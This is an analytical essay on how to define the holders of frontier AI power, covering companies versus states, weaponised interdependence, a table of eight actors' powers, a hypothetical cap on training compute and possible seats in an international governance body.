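The "either" and "joint" definitions start from the same actors but count them differently. Suppose one state has power over three builders. Under the "either" definition there are four holders, the state and the three builders, while under the "joint" definition there are three, each a builder paired with the state. For example, under the joint definition, Anthropic and the US government hold Claude only as a pair.

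### Bremmer's case for the builders

Ian Bremmer has made the best-known case for treating technology companies as powers in their own right. In a 2021 video, *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order*, he called the world "technopolar" because, he argued, understanding its future meant looking at the big technology companies as well as the United States, Europe and China. He said he had never felt that way about oil companies or banks.

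Two years later, Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman argued in *The AI power paradox* that a handful of companies outside China decided what AI models could do, who could use them and where, and that only these companies understood most of what they were creating. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* adds that such companies could cut off weaker states in a dispute over tax or content moderation.

One of Bremmer's examples in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* is Starlink, the satellite service from Elon Musk's company SpaceX that kept Ukraine online in 2022. Ukraine later asked for coverage of Crimea so that it could attack Russian naval vessels with drones, and Musk refused. Bremmer says even the Pentagon could not change his mind. But the Pentagon seems only to have asked, so we don't know how SpaceX would have responded to a government order. In 2026 the government went beyond asking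 with Anthropic, which refused the Pentagon's terms in February but took two models offline in June within hours of a letter.

In 2021 Bremmer left open whether companies or states would prevail. By 2025 he saw a "messy hybrid", with a technopolar United States, a China whose technology companies serve the Communist Party, and corporate and state power fusing in both. In *The Technopolar Paradox*, Bremmer (2025) even wrote that technology leaders had captured the American government, though he allowed that their hold might not last. "Capture" poorly describes Anthropic's relations with Washington in 2026.

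In August, Bremmer (2026) complained in *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* that almost nobody was governing AI. His complaint is compatible with the June order, because a government can switch off one company's models without having rules for the rest.

### States and the hubs that companies build

The theory of weaponised interdependence offers the best support for the controller definition. Farrell and Newman (2019) point out in *Weaponized Interdependence* that companies build a network's hubs for profit and market power, but "inadvertently provide states" with leverage across borders.

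Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to AI, where they think the hub is a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure that serves them. If they are right, Anthropic's commercial success adds to Washington's power, because an order to Anthropic affects every foreign bank or hospital that has adopted Claude.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that "whoever produces the frontier controls the frontier". They are writing about "producer states", and in their sense the United States produces Claude because Anthropic is American. Their conclusion therefore supports the controller definition, and it holds only while the state keeps its power over the company. As a claim about builders it would be false, since Anthropic had produced Fable and could not keep it on sale.

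The US government has used export law to take finished models off the market only once, but the threat of such action can influence companies even when it isn't carried out. Two weeks after the June order, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 because officials had asked it to. In March, Thomas Wright of the Brookings Institution warned, in comments reported by GZERO Media (2026), that officials could partially nationalise a company that took a wrong step, or ruin it by calling it a supply-chain risk. He thought this might make companies more cautious about working with the government, which could deprive the Pentagon of some of the help it wants. Companies also do not always give way. When the National Security Agency reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic in December to pause their cryptography research, neither announced a pause.

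Courts also make American coercion weaker than it looks, though mainly over longer periods. A judge suspended most of the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic within a month. But the June order took effect the same evening and ended before any court had ruled on whether foreign use of a model is an export, which the Harvard Law Review calls unsettled. Washington can probably count on stopping a model for some weeks, but without a statute it can't count on holding a company to a limit for ten years, as a treaty might require.

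A definition based on coercion could also admit many states. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's most advanced lithography machines, and the Japanese company Ajinomoto makes nearly all of an insulating film used in processor packaging. By that definition, Germany and Japan might count as holders of frontier AI.

In Farrell's summary of *Weaponized Interdependence*, a state needs effective jurisdiction over a network's central nodes to coerce others through it. Farrell and Newman add that commodities with many suppliers are unlikely to create this kind of power. That rules out a country whose companies sell copper or concrete to data centres, but it doesn't rule out Germany or Japan.

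A time limit would narrow the list further. If a controller had to be able to delay a builder's next model within a year, Taiwan would qualify because of TSMC, and Japan might because of the film. The Netherlands and Germany probably would not, since TSMC could keep using the lithography machines it already has.

### Counting companies and states together

Companies can also coerce one another. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which "an actor", not necessarily a state, exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. Google, for instance, could slow Anthropic down by declining to rent it more chips.

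Bremmer and Suleyman warn that a single defector could wreck an agreement. This supports counting any actor that either builds frontier AI or has coercive control over it, since that definition would leave out few potential wreckers. The drawback is double counting, because Anthropic and the US government would both be counted as having frontier capability on the basis of Claude, although Anthropic can't sell the model if the government forbids it and the government couldn't have built it.

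*AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) offers a rationale for the joint definition. It predicts that public and private power will become entangled, and that technology companies will sometimes cooperate with governments and sometimes fight them, but will not replace states.

In *Who Governs the Machine?*, a Hudson Institute report, Fried finds this tension in the Pentagon dispute. Fried thinks the underlying disagreement was more about who had the authority to interpret terms such as "autonomous weapon" than about whether such weapons were desirable. If every developer sets its own limits, a military operation could comply with one company's policy and break another's. That gives a government good reason to want the final say, but the government would still need a company to build the model.

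### Eight actors and five powers

In the table below, "doubtful" covers powers that are partial, untested or easy to lose. For a company, "stop" means withdrawing its own models from all users. For a state, it means delaying a leading builder's next model.

| Actor | Build | Run | Stop | Compel | Replace | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | No | Yes | Run: it rents its chips. Stop: it says it can't switch off Claude on classified networks. |
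| OpenAI | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | No | Yes | Run: it rents its chips. Stop: Microsoft and Los Alamos run its models on their own machines. |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | No | Yes | Stop: some customers can run Gemini in data centres with no connection to Google. |
| Moonshot | Doubtful | Doubtful | No | No | Yes | Build: its best model is about three months behind. Run: US rules limit the chips it can buy or rent. |
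| United States | No | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | Run: its copies become outdated unless developers supply new ones. Compel: Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and no court has ruled on an order to retrain a model. Replace: an official said that no other model on the market matched Mythos. |
| China | No | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Run: it has good domestic models but too few advanced chips. Compel: companies rarely refuse in public, but an order can't solve a technical problem. |
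| Netherlands | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | No | Doubtful | Run: it could run open-weight models, but not for the whole economy. Stop: withholding ASML's machines would take years to have much effect. Replace: the best open-weight models are Chinese. |
| United Kingdom | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | No | Doubtful | Run: Isambard-AI could serve researchers and some officials. Stop: Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google could carry on in California. Replace: the best open-weight models are Chinese. |

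The states in the table cannot build a frontier model, and no company can compel another builder to change one. Together, the United States and Google have every power except a guaranteed ability to compel. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) describes the dispute as showing how far the Trump administration would go to make technology companies comply. That pressure still did not get the Pentagon the terms it wanted.

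Google comes closest to being able to use its capability without anyone else's consent, because it owns both the models and the chips. It still needs TSMC to manufacture its next chips, and it needs the US government not to object. If Anthropic's account of the classified networks is right, the US government can use the model copies it holds without asking anyone, but only until they become outdated.

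Moonshot has the least power to stop other people from using its model. Rohozinski notes in *Sovereignty by Download* that the company's Kimi K2.6, which briefly led one ranking of open-weight models in April 2026, is free to download and adapt.

### Rivals, relocation and leaks

A strong rival would hurt a builder more than a controller. If Anthropic fell a year behind, it would no longer count as a builder, but the US government would keep its power over the frontier as long as the new leader was American. If the new leader were Moonshot, a Chinese firm, the government would have to rely mainly on its influence over the chip supply.

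When an AI company moves abroad, its home state loses less control over it than one might expect. China blocked Manus's sale to Meta even after Manus had moved to Singapore. If Anthropic moved to Canada, it would still rent from American cloud companies, employ many Americans and use chips that US export law covers.

If someone leaked Claude's weights publicly, it would damage both Anthropic and the US government, because neither could prevent people with enough chips from running that version. Anthropic could still train a better model, and the government could still stop Anthropic from selling it.

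A state can also undermine its own position by using it too often. The Belfer Center's *Introducing New Paper Weaponized Interdependence* gives the example of INSTEX, a company that European governments set up to trade with Iran without going through the US payment system. But INSTEX completed only one transaction, in 2020, and its owners decided to close it in 2023.

Leaving American AI would be easier than leaving the American payment system, because anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro. Customers who switched to it would depend on Beijing to keep allowing new releases.

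### A promise to limit training

Suppose an actor promises not to use more than 10^27 operations to train any one model. That is ten times the level at which President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report a training run. An H100 working at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Anthropic had the equivalent of about 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, so it could have reached the limit in:

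10^27 ÷ (1.19 × 10^6 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 2.1 million seconds, or 24 days

With a quarter of its chips, it would have needed just over three months.

If Anthropic made the promise alone, it could probably keep it for a while, because it decides what it trains. Its cloud suppliers would know roughly how many chips it was using, though not necessarily whether it was training a model or serving customers. But the promise would cover only about 6 per cent of the world's AI compute as of the end of 2025.

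Anthropic's competitors could overtake it while it still owed hundreds of billions of dollars for cloud computing. If it asked them to make the same promise, they might all face an antitrust suit. Other governments would have little legal recourse if Anthropic cheated, since companies don't normally become parties to treaties. Its own government might press it to break the promise, as the Pentagon pressed it to drop its restrictions on military use.

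A promise by the US government alone would cover far more of the world's AI compute, because American hyperscalers own over 70 per cent of it. But no current statute clearly lets the government cap a domestic training run. Export law mainly concerns foreigners, so Congress would have to pass something like the SAFE AI Act, which could let officials limit a developer's use of compute.

A formal treaty would also need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. A president could make a less formal promise by executive order, but the next president could cancel it, as Trump cancelled Biden's reporting rule. Even with a statute, officials would learn about most training runs from the companies. The government couldn't break the promise by training a model itself, but it could break it by knowingly letting a company train one.

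If the government and its builders made the promise together, each could supply what the other lacked. The companies would declare large training runs in advance, open their records to inspectors and protect employees who reported violations. The government would hold every developer under its authority to the same limit, including when they rent data centres abroad, and punish those who exceeded it. An American developer could then keep the promise without falling behind domestic rivals, and the antitrust problem would mostly disappear. A foreign government would also have a state to hold responsible.

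Inspection would still be difficult. If a company used its whole fleet, the run might take only 24 days, so a monthly visit could come too late. Secure meters on the chips would help, but they are probably years away. Until then, inspectors would have to rely on company records, electricity use and short-notice visits.

The limit would also become less strict over time. If better algorithms keep halving the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months, a run at the limit in *m* months' time will match one of 10^27 × 2^(*m*/8) operations today. After two years that is 8 × 10^27, so the government would have to cut the limit to an eighth by then to hold capability steady. Officials would need the companies' help to set the new limit, since the companies know most about how fast their algorithms are improving. Anthropic had its estimates of that rate left out of METR's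 public report.

The joint promise could also fail if the company and the government both wanted to break it. Bremmer and Suleyman wrote in 2023 that Washington and Beijing each saw pausing development as foolish unilateral disarmament. The United States would therefore want China to accept the same limit, and each side would want proof that the other was complying. Bremmer and Suleyman suggest guardrails that a third party would propose and police.

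States that control chokepoints could help enforce such an agreement. Taiwan could withhold new chips from a country that cheated, if it were willing to accept the consequences, but that country could keep training on the chips it already had. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that stopping one model doesn't address the general growth in capabilities and that the necessary collective action "just isn't possible right now".

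### Seats and votes

| Definition | Likely members | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and perhaps Meta, SpaceX and a few Chinese developers | No member could enforce a rule on the others |
| Controller | The United States, China and perhaps Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands | Members would depend on absent companies for technical knowledge |
| Either | All of these companies and states | American members could dominate |
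| Joint | American and Chinese builders, each paired with its government | Two countries could settle matters for everyone else |

The controller definition is closest to the ICJ's reasoning in 1960, when it counted ships towards the state that had jurisdiction over them. China's opposition to Taiwan's membership of bodies for sovereign states would make this definition difficult to apply to AI, a problem the judges did not face. Britain would probably get a seat only if the members accepted its authority over Google DeepMind as real power over Google's models.

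A joint seat also needs a rule for when the partners disagree, as Anthropic and the US government did in June. One possible model is the International Labour Organization, where each member state sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the annual conference, and all four vote separately. An AI body could give governments and builders separate votes within a national delegation, but it would then have to decide which of several competing companies would cast the builders' vote.

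These definitions identify whose cooperation a rule would need, but not who should decide its content. Fried quotes Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which rejects the assumption that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern". Coercive power doesn't confer that right either. The Netherlands has leverage over AI through its authority over ASML, but this doesn't give it any special right to speak for Kenya.

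Some builders accept limits on their own authority. Rozenshtein reports that days before the June order, Dario Amodei wrote that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" of models found unacceptably risky in outside assessments. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism. Chris Olah, another Anthropic founder, said at the Vatican that developers alone can't set the ethical boundaries of their systems, because competitive and financial incentives shape the technology.

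Elected governments have a stronger claim to speak for the public than companies do. CFR's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* observes that American companies generally have broad freedom to set the terms on which they sell to the government, but that only the democratic process can decide how the state uses force. That argument covers what the US government may do for Americans, who are about 4 per cent of the world's population, but it doesn't give the US government authority to decide for everyone else, many of whom use American models.

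An international body could let all its members vote on a training limit and ask the capability holders to carry it out. The holders could still refuse, so they would have a practical veto even if the voting rules gave them none.
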